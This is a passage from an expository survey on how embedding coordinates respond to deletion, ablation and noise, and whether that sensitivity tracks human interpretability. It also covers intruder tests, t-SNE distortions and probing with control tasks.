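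Retrieval can tolerate random deletion for a statistical reason as well. When a search engine ranks two documents by dot product, the gap between their scores is a sum over coordinates, in which each term is the query's value times the difference between the documents' values. Keeping k of the d coordinates at random is like estimating an election result from a poll. If the terms have standard deviation σ, the average over the kept coordinates typically differs from the full average by

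σ √(1/k − 1/d)

With 1,024 coordinates, this error is about 0.03σ after deleting half of them and 0.12σ after deleting all but 64. The order of the two documents changes only if the error is larger than the true gap between them, so pairs with small gaps switch first. Many coordinates each contribute a little to the ranking, and none has to duplicate another.

### What the task needs

In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) measured how much the effect of removing coordinates depends on the task. They kept only the first few of the 3,584 coordinates in gte-Qwen2 embeddings and scored the shortened embeddings on four kinds of task.

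| Coordinates kept | Classification | Clustering | Retrieval | Sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.34 | 22.88 | 0.39 | 38.43 |
| 8 | 85.73 | 56.13 | 4.78 | 66.49 |
| 64 | 87.11 | 67.43 | 56.08 | 80.15 |
| 512 | 87.14 | 68.06 | 67.64 | 83.44 |
| 3,584 (all) | 87.15 | 68.40 | 69.22 | 84.76 |

With only eight coordinates, classification kept 98% of its full score and retrieval kept 7%. Eight coordinates chosen at random did about as well as the first eight, so the start of the vector is not special.

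Part of the reason is that four of the five classification tasks have only two labels, such as favourable and unfavourable. One direction can separate them, and guessing gets about half right. In retrieval, the relevant documents have to outrank about 250 similar but irrelevant ones for each query, and guessing gets almost none right. A new classifier can also learn the best weights for the eight remaining coordinates, whereas cosine similarity uses them as they are.

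The embeddings themselves also differ between tasks, because gte-Qwen2 receives an instruction with each text, such as to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. Tsukagoshi and Sasano estimated that the embeddings effectively occupy about 22 dimensions with classification instructions and 32 with instructions for search queries, and they conclude that the classification embeddings are more redundant. An instruction that names the labels may also lead the encoder to largely separate the texts by label before any coordinates are removed.

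Comparing two uses of the same embeddings avoids this complication. In *Geometric Structure Predicts Per-Example Neighborhood Loss Under PCA Truncation*, Loganathan, Anand and Arivazhagan (2026) reduced 384-coordinate embeddings of 872 sentences from film reviews to their 64 leading principal components. On average, a sentence kept only about half of its ten nearest neighbours, but the label from a sentiment probe changed for at most 7.2% of the sentences. Someone who checked only the sentiment labels would not notice how much the similarities between sentences had changed.

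Kisako, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2026), in *When Is 0.1% Enough?*, show that a classification score may require very little information. They deleted coordinates and stored the remaining ones less precisely. A full gte-Qwen2 embedding takes up 114,688 bits. The best version compressed to at most 11 bits, or 0.01% of that size, kept 99.5% of the classification score but only 5.9% of the retrieval score. Eleven bits can distinguish at most 2,048 vectors, so the compression must have removed nearly everything the embedding encoded about each text.

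Takeshita and colleagues found an even larger difference between tasks in language models. They deleted half of the final activation vector in Llama 3.1 8B, which the model uses to predict the next word. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 68.1% to about 58%. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, it fell from 76.4% to about 1%. Unlike an MMLU answer, which is a single choice, a worked solution contains many words, and one bad word can ruin it. If the damaged model chose an acceptable word 95% of the time, it would write a 100-word solution without a mistake only 0.6% of the time.

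On a third benchmark, SQuAD 2.0, Llama's score fell only from 51.87 to 50.07. But Llama and a second model, Qwen 2.5 7B, both scored exactly 50.07 whichever half Takeshita and colleagues deleted. About half of the questions in SQuAD 2.0 have no answer, so 50.07 is probably the score for never giving an answer.

### Embeddings trained to be shortened

Some encoders are designed for truncation. Matryoshka representation learning, named after Russian nesting dolls, trains an encoder so that the first 64 coordinates work as an embedding by themselves, as do the first 128, the first 256 and so on. This training could plausibly explain why recent encoders tolerate the removal of coordinates.

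*To MRL or not to MRL* (Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues, 2026) trained each of five language models twice, with and without the Matryoshka method, keeping everything else the same. On retrieval and classification tasks, the ordinary embeddings nearly always did better until truncation removed about 80% of the coordinates, after which the Matryoshka embeddings did better. A comparison of eight publicly available encoders also showed no clear benefit from Matryoshka training at moderate truncation, although those encoders differ in many other ways.

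In the Matryoshka embeddings, the early coordinates varied much more from text to text than the later ones, which suggests that the training concentrates information in the early coordinates. Nanda and colleagues found that a Matryoshka-trained image network also tolerated the deletion of random coordinates, so this concentration doesn't remove the usual redundancy across coordinates.

Differences between encoders are easier to see under heavy truncation. *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings* (2026) shortened the embeddings of five encoders and used them to search patents. With 512 coordinates, all five kept 94% to 98% of their full retrieval score. With 64, the best kept 80.4% and the worst 62.5%. A small drop at 50% truncation is therefore typical of many encoders. The drop at 90% depends partly on whether training put the most useful information first, but neither drop shows what that information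 is about.

### Directions with little variance

A researcher can also delete the directions along which embeddings vary least, on the assumption that these are noise. Grzywaczewski, Płudowski and Biecek (2026), in *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise*, did this with CLIP, a network that places images and captions in the same embedding space. They calculated the principal components from more than a million images and a million captions, found a point where the variance fell sharply, and deleted every direction below it. In CLIP ViT-L/14, this removed 164 of 768 directions.

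They then tested the embeddings on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. CLIP can label a photograph without a trained classifier by comparing the photograph's embedding with the embedding of each class name. The right name was among the closest five for 91.2% of photographs before the deletion and 91.1% after it. Deleting 164 random directions instead reduced this to an average of 89.3% over 500 trials. In a larger network, SigLIP2 ViT-L/16, deleting 405 of 1,024 directions reduced accuracy from 89.0% to 88.4%, whereas deleting random directions reduced it to 83.9%.

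The comparison with random directions shows that low-variance directions matter unusually little for this task. But when Grzywaczewski and colleagues looked for the images with the largest values in the deleted directions, most of those they checked were placeholders that websites display when an image is unavailable. When they calculated the variance using only ImageNet images, the search instead turned up many pictures from Marvel films, which they suggest is because ImageNet is older than those films. No Marvel pictures appeared when they calculated the variance using images from the web.

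A direction can have low variance because the property it tracks is rare. If a property is present in a fraction p of inputs and moves the embedding a distance a along some direction, it adds p(1 − p)a² to the variance there. A property present in half of all inputs adds 0.25a², while one present in one input in 10,000 adds about 0.0001a², or 2,500 times less for the same distance a. ImageNet has no class for missing-image placeholders, so its accuracy score could not show whether the deletion had removed information about them. The deleted directions need not be specific to placeholders, since any unusual image may stand out where ordinary images barely vary.

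Low-variance directions can also improve task accuracy. *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (2026) used 64-coordinate embeddings of satellite data to map cropland. The first 43 principal components accounted for 99% of the variance, yet accuracy rose from 90.2% with the first two components to 92.3% with all 64, and was still rising slightly as the last components were added.

Deleting the directions with the most variance can improve results. In *What Egocentric Video Embeddings Encode*, Habano (2026) studied video from head-mounted cameras. In recordings of basketball, dance and soccer, the direction and height of the wearer's head accounted for 49% to 70% of the variation in the first two principal components, depending on the encoder. In workout videos, deleting the leading components made it easier to link clips from the same set of exercises. Habano attributes this to the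 deleted directions mixing useful information about the camera's view with information about the activity's appearance, which interferes with linking.

### One coordinate, then three

The 2021 cancer classifier *XOmiVAE* lost far more accuracy when its developers reversed its top coordinates together than when they reversed them one at a time. This method is based on earlier work by Morcos and colleagues. The classifier compresses measurements of 58,043 genes into 128 coordinates, which the developers ranked for each tumour type by how much they contributed to the prediction. The separate losses from the top three add up to 26.7 points on average, but reversing all three together lowered accuracy by 95.9 points.

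Either redundancy or a large margin could produce this pattern. Suppose the correct tumour type leads its closest rival by 5 points, with each of the three coordinates adding 2 to the lead and everything else together subtracting 1. Reversing one coordinate reduces the lead to 1, so the label stays correct, while reversing all three puts the correct type 7 points behind. The coordinates may hold three quite different pieces of evidence, any two of which are enough to keep the label correct.

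The losses also varied widely between tumour types. The average loss from removing the top coordinate was 11.9 points, with a standard deviation of 19.9 points across the 33 types. The average and spread would be about the same if nine types had lost 45 points each and the other 24 had lost nothing. The most important coordinate may therefore have been easy to replace for many tumour types and close to essential for a few.

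The developers had to trace a coordinate back to the genes to find out what it represented. Coordinate 35 ranked third for all three types of kidney cancer, and several of the genes that most influenced it have known roles in the kidney. Other coordinates were harder to label. The main genes influencing coordinate 42 were involved in immune responses when the classifier identified a type of lung cancer, but in blood circulation when it identified breast cancer.

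The effects of random deletion can be just as uneven. As Nanda and colleagues removed more coordinates from image embeddings, the lost accuracy came mainly from a few classes. A classifier with 33 equally common classes could fail completely on one of them, and its overall accuracy would drop by only about three percentage points. When Loganathan and colleagues shortened embeddings used to search scientific papers, search quality fell less for queries with close neighbours than for isolated ones, although this pattern did not clearly recur in a second collection.

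## Whether sensitivity tracks what people can understand

Deleting coordinates shows how much a task depends on them, but finding out whether people can understand them requires asking people. If sensitivity were a good proxy for readability, the coordinates that people understand would tend to be the ones whose removal does the most damage, or else the ones whose removal does the least.

### Spotting the outsider

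The word intrusion test, in which people look for the word that doesn't belong with a coordinate's top-scoring ones, began with topic models, which find themes in a collection of documents. Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, used it to compare ordinary word vectors with a more readable kind. Each item contained four top words and one low-scoring outsider. The word lists they printed are enough to make up two examples:

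- villages, hamlet, theorem, villagers, village
- leukemia, enterprises, wingspan, theorem, info

"Theorem" is the outsider in both items. It is easy to spot in the first, where the other four words come from one of the more readable coordinates. In the second, the other four come from a word2vec coordinate, and most people would have to guess, with a 20% chance of being right.

SPINE uses an early form of sparse autoencoder to turn 300-coordinate GloVe or word2vec vectors into vectors with 1,000 coordinates, most of them zero for any given word. Subramanian and colleagues tested 300 coordinates of each kind of vector. Three paid workers answered each item, and the majority answer counted. The table shows the results alongside the vectors' performance on some ordinary tasks.

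| | GloVe | SPINE from GloVe | word2vec | SPINE from word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider found (%) | 22.97 | 68.35 | 26.08 | 74.83 |
| All three workers agreed (%) | 22 | 47 | 18 | 48 |
| Sentiment (accuracy) | 71.37 | 72.44 | 73.50 | 72.71 |
| Type of question (accuracy) | 82.80 | 88.20 | 88.40 | 92.40 |
| Computer news (accuracy) | 71.68 | 77.47 | 72.71 | 74.38 |
| Word similarity (correlation with human ratings, × 100) | 66.82 | 64.77 | 68.42 | 62.79 |

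Workers found about three times as many outsiders with SPINE, while the score on every task changed by less than six points, up on some and down on others. So readability can change a lot while the embedding stays about equally useful. But Subramanian and colleagues found that embeddings with 2,000 or more coordinates were even more readable but did much worse on the tasks.

People can share an intuition about which word is odd even when it has nothing to do with the coordinate, so a plausible pattern may be misleading. If the workers had all been guessing, all three would have agreed on only 4% of the items. With GloVe they agreed on 22%, yet the majority answer was right only 23% of the time. Many of the unanimous answers must have been wrong, unless the workers did far worse than guessing on the remaining items.

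The test takes a lot of work, because people have to judge every coordinate separately. *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (Şenel, Utlu and colleagues, 2017) replaced the judges with a list of 6,559 words in 110 categories. If a category's words have unusual values on a coordinate, the coordinate carries information about that category. A category's average can mislead on its own. On one GloVe coordinate, words for jobs averaged 0.38, but the whole vocabulary averaged 0.37, so the coordinate may carry no information about jobs. On another, words to do with cars had nearly the same average as the vocabulary but varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.15 instead of 0.35. The measure therefore combines the difference in averages with the difference in spread. It can only detect categories on the list, whereas a person might recognise any theme.

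### Language models as judges

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, gave the intruder test to language models, using passages of text instead of single words. They tested features from sparse autoencoders trained on a small language model, SmolLM2. Each item had four passages that activated a feature and one intruder that didn't. They highlighted the activating tokens in the four passages and random tokens in the intruder, so the highlighting wouldn't give it away. Unlike most automatic methods, this one doesn't need a written explanation of each feature, which can introduce errors.

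The researchers also took the test themselves on 56 features and found the outsider 65% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Claude Sonnet 3.5, a language model from 2024, had accuracy that correlated with theirs across the features at r = 0.84. On a smaller set of 40 features, two human judges correlated with each other at 0.87, so the model agreed with people about as well as people agreed among themselves. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did worse, averaging 27% accuracy and correlating with the human scores at only 0.64.

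This makes it practical to test thousands of coordinates, but the human scores came from people who had designed the test, and they covered only one small model. Human accuracy rose to 78% on the passages with the strongest activations, so a test that uses only a coordinate's top-scoring words or passages can make the coordinate look easier to understand than it is over the rest of its range.

The format of a test can inflate scores too. In a common image test, people see pictures that activate a unit strongly and pictures that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new pictures also activates it strongly. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating pictures with moderately activating ones that revealed almost nothing about the unit. People should then have scored 50% by chance, but they scored 60.0% on the image network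 ResNet-50 and 53.6% on another, ViT-B/32. Evidently they could rule out one answer by working out what the unit did not respond to.

An earlier study rated ResNet-50 more readable than ViT-B/32, at 83% against 80%. Measured from these baselines, ViT-B/32 scores higher. Human answers are the best available measure of readability, but they still need to be compared with what people could achieve without understanding the coordinate.

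### What sensitivity does predict

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) measured how sensitive image classifiers are to damage, then compared how much removing each unit reduced performance with how specialised that unit was. A unit is one coordinate of a layer or, in a convolutional network, a whole grid of values that records where in the picture a pattern occurs. They used three networks, trained on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and MNIST (a set of handwritten digits).

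They drew ablation curves by setting more and more units to zero, in random order, and recording the accuracy at each step. For noise curves, they added Gaussian noise to every unit in proportion to how much that unit normally varied, so that doubling a unit's values would not make it look more robust. They ablated to zero because using the mean did more damage, although Li and Janson later found the opposite in GPT-2. Zero probably did less damage here because these networks turn every negative activation into zero, which makes it an ordinary value for a unit.

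Morcos and colleagues then trained some networks on pictures with shuffled labels. A network can learn such labels only by memorising them, so they tested each one on the same pictures it had trained on. Networks that had memorised labels lost accuracy sooner than ordinary ones, both when the researchers removed units and when they added noise. Morcos and colleagues suggest that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so a random disturbance is more likely to affect a part that the network depends on.

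The pattern also appeared without shuffled labels. Among 200 networks of the same design trained on CIFAR-10, the five that did best on new pictures tolerated ablation better than the five that did worst. In a further experiment, Morcos and colleagues trained 192 CIFAR-10 networks, two for each of 96 combinations of training settings, and calculated the area under each ablation curve. A network that keeps its accuracy for longer has a larger area. The area correlated with accuracy on new pictures at 0.914. (This is a Spearman correlation, which compares rankings: 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order and 0 no relation.)

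This is substantial evidence in favour of sensitivity tests, because the area predicted well which network would work best on new pictures and can be calculated without any new labelled ones. When Morcos and colleagues drew 48 of the settings at random and picked the one with the largest area, it was among the ten best 98% of the time, and its accuracy was on average within about one percentage point of the best. They caution that the method still needed testing on more complicated data.

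Robustness can also come from the training method rather than from what a network has learned about its subject. Dropout switches off a random share of the units at each training step. Morcos and colleagues found that networks trained with dropout lost little accuracy until the share of ablated units exceeded the dropout share, even if they had memorised random labels. Beyond that point, the memorising networks lost accuracy much faster than the others. A network could withstand ablation up to that point by storing the same information in several units, just as copying an embedding makes it more resistant to noise.

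### Are selective units the important ones?

Generalization belongs to the whole network, and a network can generalise well whether or not anyone can name its units. To look at individual units, Morcos and colleagues used a selectivity index:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average across all other classes. A unit that averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. Selectivity is 1 for a unit that responds only to cats and 0 for one that responds equally to every class.

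The selectivity index is a rough measure of readability because a highly selective unit is usually easy to name. But it misses units that track something other than a class. A unit that measured a picture's brightness would be easy to understand, but it would score about zero if pictures of cats, ships and lorries were equally bright. Morcos and colleagues say that they measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as brightness.

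They compared each unit's selectivity with how much the network's loss rose when they ablated that unit alone. In the MNIST network the correlation was 0.095, close to zero. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Units in early layers were less selective, and ablating them raised the loss more, which would alone make the overall correlation negative. Nearly all of the negative relationship came from those layers. In later layers, where embeddings usually come from, selectivity and importance were unrelated. The ImageNet network also showed no sign that selective units mattered more.

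Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy hides what such units do. They ablated a unit that responded to beds in a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Each class is only one 365th of the test, so those two losses together lower overall accuracy by only about 0.1 points. Ablating another unit, which responded to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

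Zhou and colleagues went on to compare the drop from ablating each unit with several of the unit's properties. One of these was close to readability. They had pictures in which people had outlined examples of 1,198 concepts, such as objects and textures, and they measured how well the area that activated a unit overlapped with the outline of its best-matching concept. The results had opposite signs for the two kinds of drop:

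- Units that matched a concept well tended to cause a *smaller* drop in overall accuracy.
- The same units tended to cause a *larger* drop on whichever class suffered most.

Selectivity predicted the single-class drop better than the match with concepts did. The total size of a unit's weights, which has nothing to do with meaning, predicted both kinds of drop well. A large drop may therefore show only that a unit has large weights.

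The bed unit's importance ranking depends on the task used to test the network, even though the unit would be equally easy to name whichever task was used. It would rank as unimportant in a test on all 365 kinds of place, but probably near the top in a test only on places to sleep.

### Training without selectivity

In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) raise a more basic objection to these experiments. They point out that ablation removes a unit from a network that has learned to rely on it, so the damage can't show whether the network needed to learn such a unit in the first place. A lack of damage doesn't show that the property is unimportant either, since several units may share it. They think this could explain why earlier studies disagreed. In one of those studies, ablating units one at a time suggested that selectivity didn't matter, while ablating many together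 suggested that it helped.

Their solution was to change selectivity during training. They added a term to the quantity that the network minimises:

loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalises selective units and a positive α rewards them. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, Leavitt and Morcos reduced average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without reducing accuracy. Reducing selectivity by a factor of about 20, almost to zero, lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder image dataset, lowering selectivity improved accuracy by more than two points. Raising selectivity made every network perform worse.

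A network could lower the penalty by moving selectivity from single units to combinations of units, as a rotation would. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the combinations with the highest selectivity, and found that the penalty had reduced selectivity there too. The networks had learned to classify pictures while relying much less on any class-specific directions. A later study, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), reports that selectivity does matter for learning during the first passes through the training data, an effect that a test on a finished network would miss.

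These results make the low correlations in Morcos and colleagues' experiment harder to interpret, but they don't support using sensitivity as a proxy for what people can understand. They show that accuracy can stay the same while units become far less specific to a class, much as it stayed roughly the same when SPINE made word vectors far more readable.

### Which sign should the proxy have?

Using sensitivity to measure readability requires deciding whether a large drop is a good or bad sign. Readable embeddings might show large drops, because if every property has its own coordinate, deleting one that the classifier uses removes the whole property. But a direction that responds to only one thing should stay steady when irrelevant details change, so readable directions might instead show small drops.

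In *Identifying interpretable visual features in artificial and biological neural systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) found some support for the second view. They looked for readable directions in an early layer of an image network by clustering similar activations. They scored each direction by the similarity among the five pictures that activated it most. This score is automatic, and a related test using the same similarity measure matched people's choices only moderately well, and only in early layers.

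They then measured how much each direction's response changed when the input picture changed slightly. The more readable directions were slightly less sensitive, with a correlation of −0.18, which accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the rankings. When Klindt and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the pictures, they again found a weak tendency for the more readable units to be steadier. Both measurements concern the response of a single direction, whether or not any classifier uses it, so neither is an accuracy drop.

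In other studies, by contrast, the more robust networks had less selective units, which are harder to match to a class. Morcos and colleagues found that batch normalization, which keeps the scale of activations steady during training, made networks more robust to ablation and their units less selective. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos report that penalising selectivity made networks more robust to realistic damage to the input, of the kind that might affect a photograph. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky had likewise treated greater sensitivity to erased words as a sign of interpretability.

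These studies perturb different things and measure readability in different ways, so they don't strictly contradict one another. But sensitivity is of little use as a proxy for readability if the sign of the correlation depends on such details. The invented embedding of colour and shape shows why a general rule is unlikely. Rotating it made both coordinates unreadable, but the average drop from deleting one coordinate stayed at 25 points.

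### Six image networks and 377 people

The largest set of human answers comes from Colin and colleagues, who compared six vision transformers, a common type of image network. Two were trained on labelled photographs. The other four (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP) are foundation models, which are trained on very large image collections, some with captions, and then adapted to many tasks. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from each network and chose those that mattered most to a classifier trained on the network's output. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 participants.

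Each participant saw nine pictures that strongly activated a feature, heatmaps of where it was active, and a synthetic picture designed to activate it. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new picture. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the median score was 86 for the larger network trained on labels, about 80 for CLIP and DINOv3, and about 71 for DINOv2 and SigLIP. Others described the feature in writing, and Colin and colleagues scored the descriptions by how well they matched the pictures and how well they agreed with one another. The larger network trained on labels scored higher than all four foundation models on these measures too.

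People judged their own understanding poorly. They were most confident that they understood the features of DINOv2, which had the lowest scores for clicking and for agreement between descriptions.

Readability did not correlate significantly with performance at classifying pictures, labelling every part of a scene, or telling which parts belong to the same object. This is weak evidence of no relationship, because with only six networks a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.81 in either direction to count as significant in this analysis. For labelling scenes, the three measures of readability had correlations of −0.54, −0.77 and −0.69, which would be large if they held up in a bigger sample. The data are compatible both with no relationship and with better networks being less readable.

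The best predictor of readability was how concentrated a feature was within the picture, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.99 across the three measures. A feature that is active on a small area, such as a dog's ear, is easier to interpret than one that is active across half the scene.

This evidence bears only indirectly on sensitivity, because Colin and colleagues measured how well each network performed, not how far its accuracy fell under perturbation. They name robustness as one of the factors they didn't examine. Morcos and colleagues found that robustness goes with accuracy, but robustness could still correlate with readability even if accuracy doesn't. Suppose robustness and accuracy correlated at 0.914 in some set of networks, and accuracy and readability didn't correlate at all. Robustness and readability could still have any correlation between −0.41 and 0.41. The two studies also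 used quite different networks.

### What a direct test would involve

A direct test would measure how readable each coordinate of an embedding is and how much accuracy drops when that same coordinate is perturbed. A researcher could give people 20 intruder items for each of 300 coordinates. The success rate for each coordinate would then typically be accurate to within about 11 percentage points. One item per coordinate, as in SPINE, is enough to compare whole embeddings but gives little information about a single coordinate. A language model could judge most of the 6,000 items if people checked a sample.

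The researcher would then set each coordinate to its mean and record the drop for a frozen classifier and for a retrained one, on several tasks and separately for each class. With 300 coordinates, a correlation stronger than about 0.11 would be unlikely to arise by chance. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the size of a unit's weights predicted the drop, so the researcher would also have to compare coordinates with weights of similar size. Otherwise, a correlation might only mean that readable coordinates have larger weights.

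Leavitt and Morcos describe a sharper test for networks. If single units that represent curves matter, ablating one should lower accuracy on round objects, and ablating a unit more selective for curves should lower it more. If the network relies on combinations of units instead, ablating the direction that best represents curves should lower accuracy more than ablating any single unit. The test is informative because either prediction could fail. The same design would work for an embedding, with coordinates in place of units.

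Adding noise to the whole embedding gives one curve for all the coordinates together, so it needs a different comparison. The researcher could rotate the embedding at random, rotate the classifier to match, and repeat the intruder test. The noise curve would stay the same, so the noise test could not detect any change in how many outsiders people find. People find few outsiders in ordinary GloVe vectors, so that number could not fall much. An embedding such as SPINE's, where they find about 70%, would be a much better starting point.

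Of these studies, Zhou and colleagues' experiment comes closest to a direct test, because it compares a measure of meaning with the accuracy drop for every unit in a layer. However, it relied on outlines of known concepts rather than people's answers about the units. Colin and colleagues warn that matching a labelled concept is not always the same as being understandable to a person. The units also came from inside image classifiers, where they are more likely to match a concept than the coordinates of a typical text embedding.

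## Reading properties from the vector with neighbours, maps and probes

Researchers can also study an embedding without altering it. The simplest way is to pick one input and list the inputs whose vectors are closest to its vector. If the neighbours of a complaint about a film's ending are other complaints about endings, the embedding probably groups reviews by what they criticise. The list is easy to read, and making it requires no labels or additional training.

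A neighbour list shows which properties most influence distance, but the embedding may encode others too. In the invented embedding of sentiment and length, short praise is 3 units from long praise and 4 from a short complaint, so its nearest neighbour shares its sentiment. Halving the sentiment coordinate destroys no information, but it puts the short complaint only 2 units away, making it the nearest neighbour. Rotating the embedding doesn't change any distances, so neighbours can't show whether the coordinates are readable.

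Neighbours also depend partly on chance. *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings* (2018) compares three sets of word2vec vectors trained on the same New York Times arts articles from different random starting values. The ten nearest neighbours of "international" differed from one set to the next. *Are Word Embedding Methods Stable and Should We Care About It?* (2021) measures this with the share of neighbours that two training runs have in common:

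stability of a word = (neighbours on both lists) / k

Here k is the length of each list. If six of a word's ten neighbours appear in both runs, its stability is 0.6. A neighbour that appears in only one run may reflect the random starting values more than the word's use in the text.

### A map as evidence of interpretability

Researchers often use t-SNE or UMAP to look at thousands of inputs at once. Both programs draw each vector as a dot on a flat map and are designed to keep neighbours together. Researchers then colour the dots by some known property and look for a pattern.

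In *Structure-agnostic protein–ligand binding affinity prediction via hierarchical representation alignment*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe their network's embeddings as "more interpretable" on the basis of such a map. The network, AlignNet, predicts how strongly a small molecule binds to a protein. They made a t-SNE map of its final embeddings for a test set of 4,314 protein–molecule pairs and coloured each dot by the true binding strength. The colours changed gradually across the map, whereas the dots from an earlier network, CheapNet, were more scattered.

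The map suggests that the embeddings encode binding strength, even for pairs outside the training set. AlignNet's predictions, which it computes from these same embeddings, had already shown this more precisely, correlating with the true values at 0.963, against 0.665 for CheapNet. One term of AlignNet's loss also encourages the smooth arrangement by rewarding the model for placing pairs with similar binding strengths close together. A map from a version trained without that term would show how much of the pattern comes from it. The map does not show which features of a protein or molecule the embedding represents, or what any direction in it means.

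### What t-SNE distorts

t-SNE starts by turning distances into similarities. If d_ij is the distance between vectors i and j, the similarity of j to i is

exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²)

where the sum runs over all the other vectors. The width σ_i differs from point to point. The program sets it so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, a number called the perplexity, which the user chooses. On the map, similarity is proportional to 1/(1 + distance²). The program moves the dots around until the similarities on the map match the original ones as closely as it can manage.

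Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the top of this fraction and every term underneath by the same factor, which cancels. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows how much this matters. Suppose points in the same cluster are 1 unit apart and points in different clusters are 3 units apart, so the squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 1,000 to each gives 1,001 and 1,009. Points in different clusters are now only 0.4% further apart than points in the same cluster, yet t-SNE can draw exactly the same map. The silhouette score, a standard measure of how well separated clusters are, falls from 0.67 to 0.004.

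Bergam and colleagues prove that any clustered t-SNE map could have come from data with arbitrarily weak clusters. They also show that nearly identical datasets can produce strikingly different maps, using 200 equidistant points whose squared distances they changed by at most about 1%. Points in real high-dimensional data are often close to equidistant.

They also tested embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 220 artificial points, placed to disrupt the neighbour relations, could halve the silhouette score of the topics on the map. Adding 1,100 outliers far from the articles did not degrade the clusters, because t-SNE placed the outliers among the articles. Someone looking for unusual inputs could therefore miss them on such a map.

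Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, studied the distortion by adding one point to a dataset, keeping the rest of the map fixed, and tracking the new dot as they moved the point steadily from one group to another. The dot could jump suddenly, which makes overlapping groups look separate. In a map of image embeddings, images that were hard for the network to classify landed inside well-separated clusters. A low perplexity caused a different fault, breaking the map into small clusters that weren't in the data. Liu and colleagues suggest checking each dot by perturbing its vector and measuring how far the dot moves. Sensitivity is easy to interpret here because it measures how reliable the map is, not what the embedding means.

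Distances between clusters are unreliable too. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers commonly interpret these distances on maps that don't preserve them. Rerunning the program helps expose some errors, but *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) warns that some maps stay extremely stable from run to run while fitting noise.

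Still, earlier proofs cited by Bergam and colleagues show that well-separated clusters in the data do appear on a t-SNE map. t-SNE may also help filter out noise because it ignores any constant added to all the squared distances. Independent noise of standard deviation s on each of d coordinates adds about 2ds² to every squared distance, and t-SNE ignores the part that is the same for all pairs. A pattern on a map is worth checking on the full vectors, usually with a probe.

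### Training a probe

A researcher builds a probe in the same way as the classifier in the noise test, but with labels for whatever property they want to find. They keep the network frozen and score the probe on inputs it didn't see in training.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed for part of speech in ELMo, an early language model that gives each word a vector influenced by the rest of the sentence. They trained probes on 39,832 sentences in which every word had one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. A linear probe, which computes one weighted sum per tag and picks the tag with the largest sum, correctly tagged 97.2% of the words in new sentences.

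A high score like this could mean that the vectors separate nouns from verbs. It could also mean that they only identify the word, and that the probe has learned from the labels that "table" is usually a noun and "eat" a verb. In that case, the grammatical knowledge is in the probe's weights, not in the embedding. When Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's basic word vectors through a layer with random weights, which had learned nothing about how words combine, a linear probe still got 96.3% right.

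### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang's remedy is the control task. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "table" might be an adverb in every sentence. The random tags were about as common as the real ones. Since they have nothing to do with language, a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

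selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, reducing the vector to 10 numbers first | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Replacing the linear probe with a network of 1,000 hidden units raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones, so the extra capacity went almost entirely into memorising. Dropout, a popular way of restraining probes, didn't reliably reduce memorising, but a much smaller hidden layer did, with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags.

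A simple probe isn't always clearly the better choice, though. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. A probe with one hidden layer got 92.3% right and a simpler one got 89.0%, so the simpler probe may miss some of the information. But the more complex probe scored 93.0% on the random version of the task, slightly better than on the real one.

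Two embeddings can rank differently on selectivity than on accuracy. The linear probe was a little less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word is easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe takes advantage of this. The second layer may represent part of speech just as well while giving the probe less opportunity to memorise.

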